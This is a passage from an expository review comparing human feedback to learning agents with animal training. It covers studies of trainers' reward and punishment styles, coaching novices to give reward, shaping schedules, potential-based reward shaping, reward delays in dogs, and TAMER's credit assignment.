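No published study seems to have had certified professionals and novices train the same learning agent. The closest evidence comes from Loftin and colleagues' tests of SABL, their algorithm for interpreting silence. They recruited volunteers from a game-design class, a computer science mailing list, a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum. The volunteers rated their dog-training experience on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert".

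Loftin and colleagues sorted sessions by how often the trainer responded to the dog's moves. In a balanced session, the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. In a reward-focused session, the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves but fewer than half of the wrong ones. A punishment-focused session was the reverse, and in an inactive session the trainer responded to fewer than half of each. They later ran the same task with paid online workers and varied what the learner looked like.

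| Trainers and learner | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 | 3 |
| Online workers, dog | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 1 | 1 |
| Online workers, robot | 188 (88%) | 21 (10%) | 0 | 4 |
| Online workers, snake | 64 (84%) | 7 (9%) | 2 | 3 |
| Online workers, arrow | 43 (83%) | 6 (12%) | 1 | 2 |

In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The relationship looked weaker in the second study, but only four of its participants had no experience, so the comparison group was very small.

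The link may also reflect the kind of dog trainer who took part. Someone who joins a positive-reinforcement group has probably already decided to avoid punishment, so the result could come from that belief rather than from practice. Volunteers who shared the mixed-methods trainers' views might have punished the virtual dog as readily as the online workers did.

The gap between volunteers and online workers is large, but they differed in more than experience. The workers earned 25 cents and in most of the studies could double this if their agent learned at least 90 per cent of the task, which gave them a reason to respond to everything it did. Loftin and colleagues also left out workers' sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. The researchers assigned one of two algorithms at random, so about half of the workers' agents probably learned nothing from silence. These agents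 learn more slowly from someone who leaves mistakes unanswered, so leaving out the low-scoring sessions may have removed more reward-focused sessions than balanced ones.

The learner's appearance made little difference. Workers were reward-focused slightly more often with the dog than with the robot, but neither this difference nor the one between the snake and the arrow was significant. Among the reward-focused workers, those with dog-training experience seemed to treat the dog and the robot alike, while those without it seemed to use this style more with the dog. If that pattern is real, experienced trainers keep their habits when they train a machine, while other people hold back from punishing something that looks like a pet. But the pattern comes from only 46 sessions, split by both experience and appearance.

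Loftin and colleagues also made the dog cry out when a worker punished it. About 24 per cent of sessions with the cry were reward-focused, compared with 14 per cent without it at the lower bonus and 10 per cent at a higher one. They conclude that such cues influenced workers' choice of style, but their tests found no significant difference between the conditions.

### Mistakes and wasted technique

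Loftin and colleagues also estimated how often people gave the wrong signal, such as a punishment for a correct move. The rate was 0.085 for the volunteers, who included the dog trainers, and 0.034 for online workers who trained a dog or a robot. One volunteer mentioned hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another blamed poor timing.

This does not show that experience makes people careless, because the two rates are for whole groups rather than for experienced and inexperienced people. Also, Loftin and colleagues could count a mistake only when someone gave an explicit signal, so a trainer's style can affect the rate.

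Suppose two trainers each misjudge 5 per cent of moves while the dog is still running in random directions, so that three in four moves are wrong. If the first trainer responds to 90 per cent of all moves, 5 per cent of those signals will be mistaken. The second trainer responds to 90 per cent of the moves that seem right but only 10 per cent of those that seem wrong. Although both trainers judge the dog equally well, about 11 per cent of the second trainer's signals will be mistaken, because this trainer rewards most of the wrong moves that look right and stays silent about most of the wrong moves that look wrong.

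Trainers' professional habits can slow a learner down if its designer has not allowed for them. The version of SABL that ignores silence learned all 12 responses in 53 per cent of sessions in the first volunteer study, but in only 23 per cent in the second, where dog-training experience was much more common. It also needed more steps on average. Loftin and colleagues attribute the slower learning to experienced trainers leaving mistakes unanswered, which gave this version less to learn from. In the second study, I-SABL, which interprets silence, succeeded about twice as often as the version that ignores it. The people in the two studies may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a trainer's skill helps only if the learner can interpret the trainer's feedback.

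These experiments tested very little of what Martin considers expertise. A move did not affect where the next rat appeared, so people could teach each move on its own and did not have to build up a behaviour in stages. Trainers had only one strength of reward and one of punishment. The researchers did not measure how promptly people responded, and a cartoon dog has almost no body language to read. The experiments do compare how often people with different backgrounds punish mistakes or ignore them.

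### Coaching the teacher

If professionals give reward differently from lay people, a designer could adapt the algorithm to lay people or train them to suit it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried training people in a study with 20 novices. Each novice used a slider to set a reward for each of eight possible moves by a robot arm. The paper calls these ratings "reward demonstrations", although the novices did not show the robot how to move. The arm then learned from the ratings how to reach a target.

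The ideal reward came from a formula. If the arm is $d$ millimetres from the target and makes a move of $m$ millimetres, the reward is

$$-0.01\,(d^2 + m^2)$$

From 50 millimetres away, a 10-millimetre move earns $-0.01 \times (2500 + 100) = -26$, whether the arm moves towards the target or directly away from it. The arm can still learn to approach the target because it adds up future rewards, and later moves are penalised less if they start closer to the target. An animal trainer would find these scores perverse because a step in the right direction scores no better than one in the wrong direction. The scores would also fail with a TAMER agent, which takes the action with the best immediate score and would therefore learn to stay still.

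Ten of the novices practised with a second bar, beside the slider, that showed the ideal reward. Their practice had five stages. For example, they learned that direction did not matter before learning that larger moves should score lower. The other ten practised without the bar. Afterwards, the ratings from the group with the bar were 83 per cent closer to the ideal than before, and the error in the arm's path fell by 89 per cent. The group without the bar did not improve significantly.

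Everyone also rated moves for a second task that nobody had been coached on, reaching a line instead of a point. The coached group's rating errors fell by 64 per cent. The arm's path error fell by 70 per cent, but not significantly (p = 0.27), so this is weak evidence that the robot learned the new task better. Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of moving earn the same total reward in this task, which would make the robot's performance a poor measure of the teaching.

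The study offers some support for the view that feedback could be a fixed evaluation, at least after training. The defence of TAMER depended on whether people can keep to a constant scale, and these novices learned to do so in one short course. But they rated only eight moves at a time, and the robot did not change while they were rating it, so they had no reason to grow stricter or to praise progress. They also learned to match a formula that the researchers already knew, and for many tasks that need a human teacher, nobody has such a formula to compare with people's ratings.

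People who coach novice animal handlers teach them a procedure instead of a scale. *Training shelter volunteers to teach dog compliance* (Howard and DiGennaro Reed, 2014) measured how closely shelter volunteers followed the correct steps when teaching dogs to sit and wait. According to the abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *Practitioner Development*, all the volunteers followed the steps poorly before any coaching and after written instructions, but did better after watching a video model. Many experiments give the people who train an agent only short written instructions, so those experiments may underestimate what lay people could do.

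Longer coaching can bring amateurs to a working standard. *Opportunities and challenges in training volunteer wildlife detection dog-handler teams* (Grimm-Seyfarth, Harms and colleagues, 2026) reports on 30 German volunteers who trained 31 pet dogs to search for invasive plants such as Japanese knotweed. Professional trainers met them online every month, commented on videos of their sessions and gave them a detailed plan with an explicit criterion for each step. To complete the first phase, for example, a dog had to stare at the target for five seconds without touching it. The handlers used only positive reinforcement.

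Of the 31 teams, 27 completed the online training and 24 the practical seminar. Only 12 took the final field test, and 11 of them passed. The handler's motivation predicted which teams became operational, but performance in the earlier stages did not. Grimm-Seyfarth and colleagues had favoured applicants with experience of dog training, dog sports or scent work, and the project had no uncoached group, so it is unclear how much the coaching contributed to the pass rate. The project does show that some committed amateurs can teach a demanding task with professional help, though this took about a year and most teams stopped before the end.

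Designers can also build some of the help into the agent. Neuroscience News' *Animal Training Techniques Teach Robots New Tricks* describes a virtual dog, built at Washington State University, that moved slowly when it was unsure what to do and sped up as it gained confidence, so people who could not program could tell when it needed clearer feedback. The dog's speed replaces a little of the body language that Martin's experts rely on. According to Washington State University's *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks*, the team hoped the program might eventually help people become better animal trainers too. Li and colleagues describe agents that showed the trainer their past and present performance, or compared it with that of agents trained by other people. These displays address the amount of feedback people give more than its quality.

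### Children and other lay teachers

Children can also teach by feedback. In *Teachable Robots for Education*, Tarakli (2025) had primary-school pupils teach a robot by evaluating its answers. The pupils were more engaged with the robot than when practising alone, and in some cases they remembered the material better. These results show what the children gained from teaching, but not whether they gave reward as an adult or a dog trainer would. Tarakli also had to build a separate system to interpret the children's feedback, because their natural comments varied and did not come as scores.

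Many adults would rather not teach by reward. Bhandari, Sero and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots*, asked 20 people to teach a mobile robot simple navigation through an interface modelled on how people interact with dogs. The participants clearly preferred demonstrating the task to giving feedback on the robot's attempts. Those with more experience of technology gave more accurate demonstrations, so expertise other than a dog trainer's can also make someone a better teacher.

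This preference may explain why so many of Sophie's teachers in the baking task tried to use the reward bar to show the robot what to do next. Ten other novices in Sun and colleagues' study demonstrated the arm's movements instead of scoring them. Their robot followed the ideal path more closely for about the first 2.8 seconds of the first task and the first 0.7 seconds of the second. Over longer periods, the robots trained on coached novices' rewards did better. Demonstration therefore worked better for short movements, but not for keeping the arm stable afterwards.

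Professional trainers also use more than reward. Martin's experts prompt an animal with a hand or a target, and Loftin and colleagues cite research in which film directors, golf instructors and emergency-call operators explained consequences and checked that the learner had understood. A lay person who wants to show a robot what to do behaves more like these experts than one who only presses a reward button.

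Robot designers have begun to borrow these other techniques from dog trainers. Paci, Tiddi and colleagues (2023), in *Who's a Good Robot?!*, proposed a framework that bases lessons between people and robots on dog training. *Teaching Robots Like Dogs* (2026) applies luring to a four-legged robot. The user leads the robot with a rod while giving gestures and spoken commands, and the system reconstructs the scene in a simulator so that the robot can learn from only a few demonstrations.

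Martin warns that an animal can come to rely on a prompt, such as a lure, if the trainer uses it for too long, so experts withdraw it as soon as the animal performs the behaviour without hesitation. A person teaching a robot with a rod would also have to judge when the robot is ready to follow the command alone.

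## Can an agent learn from rewards for successive approximations?

Loftin and colleagues' virtual dog could already run in every direction, so its trainers only had to tell it which one was right. Trainers need shaping when an animal would almost never produce the whole behaviour by itself. In Skinner's example, a hungry pigeon has to peck a spot on the wall of its box. The trainer first gives food for any slight turn towards the spot. Once the pigeon turns often, the trainer gives food only for moving towards the spot, then only for positions closer to it, then only for moving the head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with the beak.

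Before the old response fades, the animal usually tries a burst of variations on it, and the trainer rewards whichever comes closest to the target. Shaping therefore relies on the animal to produce the next approximation.

### How fast to raise the criterion

If the trainer raises the criterion too fast, the animal stops earning food and may give up the behaviour it had already learned. Staying too long at one step makes the lesson longer than necessary and gives the animal a well-practised habit that it must later abandon.

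*Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) studied this trade-off with simulated learners. The learner had to perform a sequence of actions in order, and a simulated teacher decided how many it had to get right to earn a reward. Without shaping, rewards quickly become too rare to learn from as the sequence gets longer. A learner with a 15 per cent chance of getting each of five actions right would complete the sequence about once in 13,000 attempts.

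The simplest teacher added one action whenever the learner's recent success rate passed a threshold. This worked well when the learner had a fair chance of discovering each new action, but failed abruptly when that chance was below about 15 per cent. Each time the teacher added an action, the learner performed the old actions correctly, got the new one wrong and received no reward. These failures also weakened the old actions, so the learner could lose the whole sequence before it discovered the new action.

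Tong and colleagues then used a planning program to search for a nearly optimal teacher. The teacher it found kept returning to easier levels before moving up again. They condensed its behaviour into a simple rule: raise the difficulty when the success rate is high, keep it the same while the rate is improving (even if it is still low), and lower it when the rate is falling.

The rule also worked for neural networks that had to follow a broken, winding odour trail for a single reward at the end. A network that trained only on the hardest trails never earned a reward in about 1,000 rounds. Networks trained on trails selected using the rule learned the task and did better than networks whose trails simply got harder step by step or came in random order.

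Experimenters who train mice to run along virtual corridors already do something similar, often going back a stage when a mouse seems confused. A trainer can also split a difficult step into smaller ones. But Tong and colleagues note that very small steps waste time, because the teacher has to check the learner's performance at each one. They have not yet tried their rule on animals.

Large steps worked well with real pigeons in an older experiment. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues gave grain for pecks at a place that they moved back and forth across an area ten inches wide. Steps of half an inch to three inches all worked, and larger steps moved the pecks further. Moving the place after every 25 rewards worked about as well as moving it after as many as 400.

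The two results are compatible if the size of a step is measured by how often the learner already succeeds at it. A pigeon that pecks in slightly different places will sometimes hit the new location by chance, so a three-inch shift may have been an easier step than it looks. Tong and colleagues' learner, by contrast, had to find a whole new action.

Teaching the parts of a task first can also help a program that has to combine them later. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) modelled this with a neural network and found that training time and how well training withstood noise depended on whether the network learned the component tasks first or started with the whole task.

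### The percentile schedule

A percentile schedule is a shaping rule precise enough for a computer to follow. The psychologist John Platt developed the first of these schedules in the early 1970s. The trainer chooses $w$, the share of responses that should earn a reward, and $m$, the number of recent responses to compare with. A new response earns a reward if it beats the $k$-th lowest of the last $m$, where

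$$k = (m+1)(1-w)$$

The formula comes from counting gaps. The last $m$ responses, sorted from lowest to highest, leave $m+1$ gaps where the next one could fall, including those below the lowest and above the highest. If the responses are independent and the animal's behaviour is not changing, the next response is equally likely to fall in each gap. Since $k$ of the gaps lie below the $k$-th lowest response, the chance that the next response beats it is $1 - k/(m+1)$, which equals $w$.

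Suppose a trainer wants to reward 40 per cent of a dog's moves towards a cupboard and compares each move with the last nine. Then $k = 10 \times 0.6 = 6$. The last nine moves, from oldest to newest, covered 20, 35, 10, 50, 25, 40, 15, 30 and 45 centimetres. In order of size they are

$$10,\ 15,\ 20,\ 25,\ 30,\ \mathbf{35},\ 40,\ 45,\ 50$$

The sixth lowest distance is 35 centimetres, so the dog has to move more than that to get food. It moves 38 and gets food. The 38 replaces the oldest distance, 20, which raises the sixth lowest to 38. The dog then moves 36 centimetres and gets nothing, although the same move would have earned food one attempt earlier.

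The criterion can also fall. If the dog tires and its next four moves are all between 11 and 14 centimetres, the sixth lowest drops to 30 centimetres. The rule therefore makes the lesson easier even if nobody notices that the dog is struggling. If a trainer instead raises the criterion in occasional large steps, the rate of reward drops after each step and climbs again as the animal catches up.

In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka proposed using percentile schedules outside the laboratory because they standardize the procedure across trainers while adjusting to what each individual can do. The trainer doesn't need to measure the responses, only rank them. In Skinner's cupboard lesson, for example, sitting still could rank lowest and touching the handle highest.

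The basic rule has no end point, because it always requires the animal to beat most of its recent responses. In *Directional Selection of Response Numerosity*, a study of pigeons that had to make longer and longer runs of pecks, some birds stopped responding altogether once their average run was long. They stopped even though a steady share of their runs was rewarded, perhaps because each reward required more and more pecks.

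Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, avoided this problem by adding a target. Each of their 30 rats pressed a left lever as many times as it liked and then pressed a right lever to end the trial. At first, every trial had a one-in-three chance of earning a food pellet, however many times the rat pressed, and the rats averaged about three left presses. The researchers then set a target of 12. A run of left presses now earned a pellet if it was closer to 12 than about two thirds of the recent runs on the same side of 12. Within about 20 sessions, the average rose to just over ten presses.

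The share of trials that earned a pellet stayed at about a third throughout, so the rats worked harder for each pellet, and most got fewer pellets per minute. One rat made almost nothing but single presses for about 15 sessions and earned food at a high rate. Then its runs grew longer too, and its rate of reward fell by almost two thirds. Only one of the 30 rats went back to short runs permanently.

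A reward maximiser that looked far enough ahead would have kept its runs short, because longer runs only raised the standard. The rats instead did what was most likely to earn food on the current trial. A machine fed these rats, so their behaviour is hard to see as a response to a message. This supports the idea that real dogs might not exploit positive reward cycles because they give little weight to later rewards, which is a simpler explanation than Ho and colleagues'.

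### Shaping by rule and by hand

Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989), in *Algorithmic Shaping and Misbehavior in the Acquisition of Token Deposit by Rats*, compared a computer's decisions about which actions to reward with a person's. Their rats had to drop ball bearings down a hole in the floor. An experimenter recorded actions likely to lead up to this, and a program that imitated ordinary shaping decided which ones to reward. Eight of ten rats learned the task in the first experiment. All five learned it in the second, in the same median number of sessions as rats that a person had shaped in the usual way.

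With so few animals, the equal medians cannot rule out a moderate difference. A person still had to recognise promising actions, so the program replaced only the decision about when to reward. Many rats also handled and chewed the ball bearings too much, even when this reduced their rewards, much as the Brelands' raccoon kept rubbing its coins. A better rule for moving the criterion would not necessarily stop this habit.

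### One lesson, several learners

The learning algorithms in earlier sections would respond to shaping very differently from one another. Suppose a simulated pigeon can make a slight turn or a full turn towards the spot, and returns to its starting position after each turn. The trainer rewards ten slight turns with 1 each and then raises the criterion. The pigeon makes five more slight turns, which earn nothing, and then only full turns, which earn 1 each. The table shows how many rewarded full turns each learner needs before it prefers them to slight turns. The last column gives the number needed if the trainer scolds the five late slight turns, at −1 each, instead of ignoring them.

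| How the learner uses feedback | Late slight turns ignored | Late slight turns scolded |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores, skipping silence | Never (a tie) | 1 |
| Averages the scores, counting silence as zero | 1 | 1 |
| Maximises total reward (Q-learner) | 4 | 1 |
| Reads rewards as labels of correctness (Advise) | 11 | 6 |
| Treats rewards as advantages (COACH) | 7 | 5 |

An averaging learner that skips silence, as TAMER does, can't tell that the criterion has risen, because slight and full turns both average 1. If the learner counts silence as zero, the average for a slight turn falls to 10/15, or 0.67, and a full turn rewarded once has a higher average.

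The maximiser in the table uses the baking robot Sophie's step size (0.3) and discount factor (0.75). Its estimate for a slight turn reaches 2.17 after ten rewards and is still 1.47 after five unrewarded turns. The estimate falls slowly because it also includes the reward expected after each turn. With a discount factor of zero, it would drop to 0.16 over the same five turns, and a single reward for a full turn would give the full turn a higher estimate.

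Advise keeps the early step longest. It treats each reward as lasting evidence that the slight turn is right, so the full turn needs more rewards than the slight turn ever received. If the trainer had the habits in the SABL example, a learner that interprets silence would use the five silences to reduce the number of rewarded full turns it needs from 11 to 7. But it would still assume that one answer had been right all along, when the trainer had first wanted a slight turn and later a full one.

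With a step size of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, COACH makes a slight turn 69 per cent of the time after the first ten rewards. The five silences don't change this probability. The full turn then becomes as likely as the slight turn after seven rewards, because COACH makes larger changes when it receives a reward for a less likely action.

The numbers depend on these settings, but the differences grow when the trainer stays too long at the first step. If the trainer rewards 100 slight turns instead of ten and then ignores five, Advise needs 101 rewarded full turns, COACH about 19 and the Q-learner seven. The Q-learner benefits from giving old rewards less and less weight, while Advise weights all rewards equally. A message learner could avoid much of the delay by allowing for trainers who teach in stages, but it would have many more possible lessons to consider.

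The comparison is too favourable to all these learners in one respect, because it assumes that they make full turns. A program that always takes the action with the highest score, and has no other source of variation, might never make one, so its trainer would have nothing new to reward. Even if the program counts silence as zero, its average for a slight turn after $n$ unrewarded attempts is $10/(10+n)$, which always stays above the full turn's starting score of zero. A real pigeon begins to vary its movements when the food stops. COACH chooses at random, so it would still make a full turn 31 per cent of the time.

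### Why this differs from reward shaping

In reward shaping, a programmer adds extra rewards to a task that already has one. A robot might get a reward of 10 for touching the cupboard handle and small bonuses for getting closer, so that it doesn't have to find the handle by chance. But it might learn to collect the bonuses and ignore the handle.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The programmer gives each state a number called its potential, $\Phi(s)$, which might measure how close the robot is to the handle. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

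$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 0 far from the cupboard and 10 near it, and the discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.9. Walking up earns a bonus of 9, and walking away brings a penalty of 10. A robot that walks up and then back gets $9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 0$, so it gains nothing by pacing.

The same cancellation happens along any route. In the discounted total, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first:

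$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds if the potentials are bounded and the session either goes on forever or ends in a state with a potential of zero. The bonuses then change the total for every policy by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best. They can still make learning much faster.

A trainer's rewards don't have to follow this rule. A dog gets food for walking up and loses nothing for walking away, so in the example it would gain 9 from each round trip. The trainer also changes the reward for a movement. In the pigeon's lesson, a slight turn first earned 1 and later 0, and no fixed potential can produce both rewards for the same movement.

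A potential can change over time and still preserve the best policy if each bonus uses the states' potentials at the times the agent visits them, because the terms still cancel. The trainer would still have to take back earlier bonuses when the animal lost ground. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists shifting feedback as one case that the classical guarantee for a fixed potential does not cover. It also treats how the speed of reward changes relates to the stability of learning as an unsolved problem. Deciding when to raise the criterion is the trainer's version of this problem.

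The two methods also have different aims. A programmer who uses potentials wants the bonuses to leave the best policy unchanged. An animal trainer usually has no task reward separate from the food, and deliberately makes a slight turn the best thing to do for a while. A maximiser that settles on the slight turn during the first stage has learned what the trainer was rewarding. Whether it reaches the final behaviour depends on how readily it then gives up the slight turn.

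### Robots and dog training

FETCH-R, Paci and colleagues' framework based on dog training, is meant to make teaching more intuitive for people who now have to adapt to how a robot learns. It guides researchers in designing lessons but does not supply a learning algorithm, so it does not specify whether a robot should treat praise as a score, a message or an advantage.

*Teaching Robots Like Dogs* trained a robot without praise or treats. Its system, LURE, needs two people to collect the data. One gives commands, such as pointing and saying "go there", while the other leads the robot with a rod. The system records the rod's position at each moment and treats it as where the robot should have gone.

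The robot could already walk and jump before the lesson. It had to learn to work out the intended destination, $g^*$, from the person's commands, its own state and the obstacles around it. Training reduces the squared distance between this destination and the robot's prediction, $g$:

$$\lVert g^* - g \rVert^2$$

This is learning from demonstration, because the rod's position shows the robot the right answer directly, whereas a dog given food learns only that its last attempt was good enough. MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot also followed a lure, but its trainer then pressed a button to reward it. With LURE, nobody has to judge when to withdraw the lure, because the part of the program that chooses a destination never receives the rod's position as an input, so it learns without it from the start.

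One feature does resemble a trainer's patience. Early in its simulated practice, the robot often falls behind the recorded commands, so about half the time the system holds the current command until the robot reaches its goal. The training method's success rates were 13.7 per cent higher with this feature than without it.

With less than an hour of demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 97.15 per cent of simulated trials across six tasks, which included jumping over a box and weaving between tyres. The real robot also completed an obstacle course five times in a row. For three new users, the success rate in simulation rose from 64–81 per cent to 91–99 per cent after they provided an average of 4.5 minutes of extra data each.

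The robot needed both speech and gestures. With gestures alone, it succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on average, because a wave or a point can mean several things. With speech alone, it did no better on average. The main exception was "jump over", where it succeeded 67 per cent of the time with speech alone because it could see the box without anyone pointing to it.

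## How late does the reward come, and what does the delay do?

Shaping works only if the reward coincides with the movement that earned it. If a pigeon turns slightly towards the spot and the grain arrives a second later, the bird may already have turned back. *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs* (Browne, 2015) measured how late dog owners give rewards and tested the one-second delay that Skinner had warned against.

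### How quickly owners reward their dogs

Browne filmed 15 owners in beginners' classes at three New Zealand dog clubs and timed events from the video, frame by frame. The dogs obeyed 53 per cent of 1,810 commands to sit or lie down, and the owners rewarded fewer than half of these correct responses, which left 405 to time. Praise usually came first and began an average of 0.62 seconds after the dog was in position, though individual owners' averages ranged from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds.

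The average recorded delay for food was 0.98 seconds, but the dogs generally waited longer than that because Browne timed a second reward from the first. When food followed praise, the recorded delay covers only the gap between the two. A dog that heard "good dog" after 0.62 seconds would typically have got its treat about a second after the praise.

A gap of this length gives the dog time to do something else. One owner repeatedly told a dog to sit and then rewarded it for lying down, because the dog had changed position before the reward arrived.

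Owners whose dogs obeyed more commands took significantly longer to praise them, the opposite of what Browne expected. Browne suggests that people may reward a novice dog at once but expect a more experienced one to hold its position. The study had only 15 owners, so this explanation is a guess. These owners had also paid for classes and had an instructor coaching them, so other owners may be slower.

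### What a one-second delay does

To test the delay by itself, Browne put each dog alone in a pen with two food-scented boxes. When the dog put its head into the yellow box, it broke an infrared beam, which set off a beep and released a piece of food. The dogs had already learned that the beep meant food. Most had up to two half-hour sessions to learn the task.

There were 20 dogs in each of three groups. The times and response rates in the table are averages for dogs that learned.

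| When the reward came | Dogs that learned | Time to learn | Responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep and food at once | 12 (60%) | 9 min 18 s | 15.9 |
| Beep and food after 1 second | 5 (25%) | 24 min 38 s | 9.8 |
| Beep at once, food after 1 second | 8 (40%) | 29 min 52 s | 11.2 |

The differences in how many dogs learned (p = 0.079) and in response rates (p = 0.075) were not statistically significant. Learning times did differ significantly across the three groups, but when Browne compared the groups in pairs, the only significant difference was between immediate food and an immediate beep with delayed food (p = 0.045). Three more dogs learned with the early beep than without it, but the dogs that heard it learned no faster, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a beep makes up for late food.

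Browne also assigned dogs to groups according to how the equipment was set up at the time, not at random. Of the 111 dogs recruited, 51 dropped out, many because being left alone distressed them or the feeder frightened them.

The 27 dogs that failed with delayed food provide more persuasive evidence. When Browne gave them food immediately, 13 learned, in just under six minutes on average. But the dogs had already spent two or more sessions in the pen, and Browne did not keep a comparison group on delayed food to show how many would have learned anyway.

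A one-second delay mattered in this task because it was long enough for a dog to take its head out of the box. Browne notes that rats and pigeons have learned to press levers and peck keys for food that came about 30 seconds late, but one of those experiments ran for 20 sessions, with the animals kept at 70 per cent of their normal weight. A delay may therefore slow a pet dog's learning without preventing it.

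### The movement before the praise

Pet dogs evidently learn from owners who are often more than a second late with the food. To find out how, Browne filmed 21 owners, mostly at home, teaching their dogs something new, such as touching a wand with the nose. In 216 of 287 trials (75 per cent), the owner's first response to a correct action was a movement, usually of the hand towards the food or the dog. This movement came an average of 0.31 seconds after the action.

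In the most common sequence, the owner moved after 0.32 seconds, praised the dog 0.24 seconds later and delivered the food 0.83 seconds after that. The dog waited 1.4 seconds for its treat but could see it coming after about a third of a second.

The movement was also a better sign of food than the praise. Food followed in 94 per cent of the trials that began with a movement and 69 per cent of those that began with praise or a click. Browne argues that the owner's hand may act as an accidental marker, since dogs are good at following human gestures.

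This is plausible. The videos show that dogs have an early signal available, but Browne did not measure the dogs' learning in this study or compare owners who moved with owners who kept still. A hand also has to move before it can deliver food, so the order of events is partly unavoidable.

### Whether a marker solves the problem

Trainers use a clicker to signal that a reward is coming, which the owner's hand may also do by accident. In the detection-dog study by Lazarowski and colleagues, 14 of the 28 Labradors heard a click before they got the ball, and the other 14 got only the ball. The two groups needed similar numbers of trials to learn to sit on command and to complete the first three steps of scent training. In the fourth and last step, the dogs trained with a clicker needed an average of 36 trials, and the others needed 68.2.

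The real gap was probably larger, because five dogs in the ball-only group reached the limit on sessions without meeting the criterion.

The last step required more precision than the others. The dog worked off the lead, with the trainer about 2.5 metres from the row of boxes. It had to sit close to the box containing the target odour, look towards it and stay there for two seconds. Dogs trained without a marker often looked up at the trainer or backed away to catch the ball, and getting the ball then rewarded these movements.

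In a test after training, the clicker dogs faced the box in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 69 per cent for the other group, and sat about nine centimetres closer to it. The click had improved how precisely the dogs pointed out the box, but the two groups were equally good at finding the odour.

Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, found no significant advantage for the clicker in three experiments with shelter puppies. They compared food after a click with food alone and food after the made-up word "chee". They taught 89 puppies to sit for longer and longer, 75 to touch a cone while the trainer stood further and further away, and 90 to touch particular blocks in a row. In the sitting experiment, puppies trained with food alone sat for significantly longer than those that heard the word.

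Earlier studies mostly agree with this. Gilchrist and colleagues cite experiments in which a clicker did not speed up training for dogs learning to open a bread box or horses learning to touch a cone. They found one exception, a study in which piglets learned to fetch in fewer trials with a click than with a spoken word. That study had no group trained with food alone.

The measured delays do not fit well with the obvious explanation, that a click helps only when the main reward is slow to arrive. In Lazarowski and colleagues' study, the ball came three to four seconds after the correct response in both groups. Gilchrist and colleagues' puppies waited almost as long for food in two of the three experiments, at 2.5 to 3.1 seconds for sitting and 2.5 to 4 seconds for the cone. Only the puppies touching blocks got their food quickly, after 1.2 to 1.5 seconds.

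The animal's task during the wait may matter more. A puppy that has touched a cone can turn to watch the trainer without spoiling its response. If it sees a hand reach for the food, the click adds little. Browne makes this point about two earlier clicker studies in which trainers fed the animals by hand. A detection dog has to keep looking at the box, so it can hear a click but cannot watch the trainer's hand.

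The amount of training also differed. The Labradors had more than 200 trials each, while the puppies had a single session, limited to 50 trials in the first two experiments. Gilchrist and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could have missed a small effect. Lazarowski and colleagues used one trainer, who necessarily knew which group each dog was in, so their result needs repeating with other trainers.

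Lazarowski and colleagues also measured a professional's timing, which is rarely done. In a sample of videos, their trainer, who had years of experience with clickers, clicked about one second after the correct response. Browne's club owners started to praise their dogs sooner, but the comparison is unfair because the trainer had to check the dog's distance from the box and the direction of its head as well as whether it was sitting.

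Automatic dog training also involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. NC State's *New Tech Uses Hardware, Software to Train Dogs More Efficiently* (2016) describes a harness with sensors that triggered a beep and a treat when the dog sat. If the program waited until the posture was certain, the treat came too late to be useful, but if it responded immediately, it often rewarded the wrong posture.

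The researchers tuned the program with 16 volunteers and their dogs, then compared it with an expert human trainer. The program rewarded the right posture 96 per cent of the time and the expert 100 per cent. Their average response times were about the same, but the expert's varied a great deal while the program's hardly varied.

### The decisions a robot makes while its trainer reacts

A program gets its reward as soon as the person presses a button, just as a dog hears a click immediately, so the only delay left is the time the person takes to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put this at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A delay that short makes no difference to a program that acts every few seconds, but their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. By the time its trainer could press a button, it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions.

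If the robot gave all the credit to its latest action, it would often learn the wrong thing. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) shows this in a simulated maze. Adding feedback to the maze's own reward helped a Q-learner based on a neural network when the feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, the learner did about as well as with no feedback. A version that learned a separate TAMER-style model of the feedback did better when feedback was delayed.

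### Spreading the credit

TAMER's remedy is to divide each signal among several recent actions. The designer first chooses a probability distribution, $f$, for the trainer's delay. When feedback arrives, the program calculates how likely it is that the person was responding to each recent action. Warnell and colleagues write this probability as

$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f(t)\,dt$$

where the action started at time $t^s$ and ended at $t^e$, and the feedback came at $t^f$. In other words, $w$ is the chance that the trainer's delay was long enough to reach back to the action but not so long that it reached past it.

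Suppose each action lasts half a second, and the designer assumes that every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The dog sits, then barks, and the trainer presses the button just as the bark ends. The bark covers delays from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, which is half of the assumed range. The sit covers the other half, from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, so each action gets a credit of 0.5.

For Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues assumed a much wider range, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The sit would then get a credit of 0.13 and the bark 0.08, and the rest would go to earlier actions. A wide window is more likely to include the right action, but it gives that action a smaller share.

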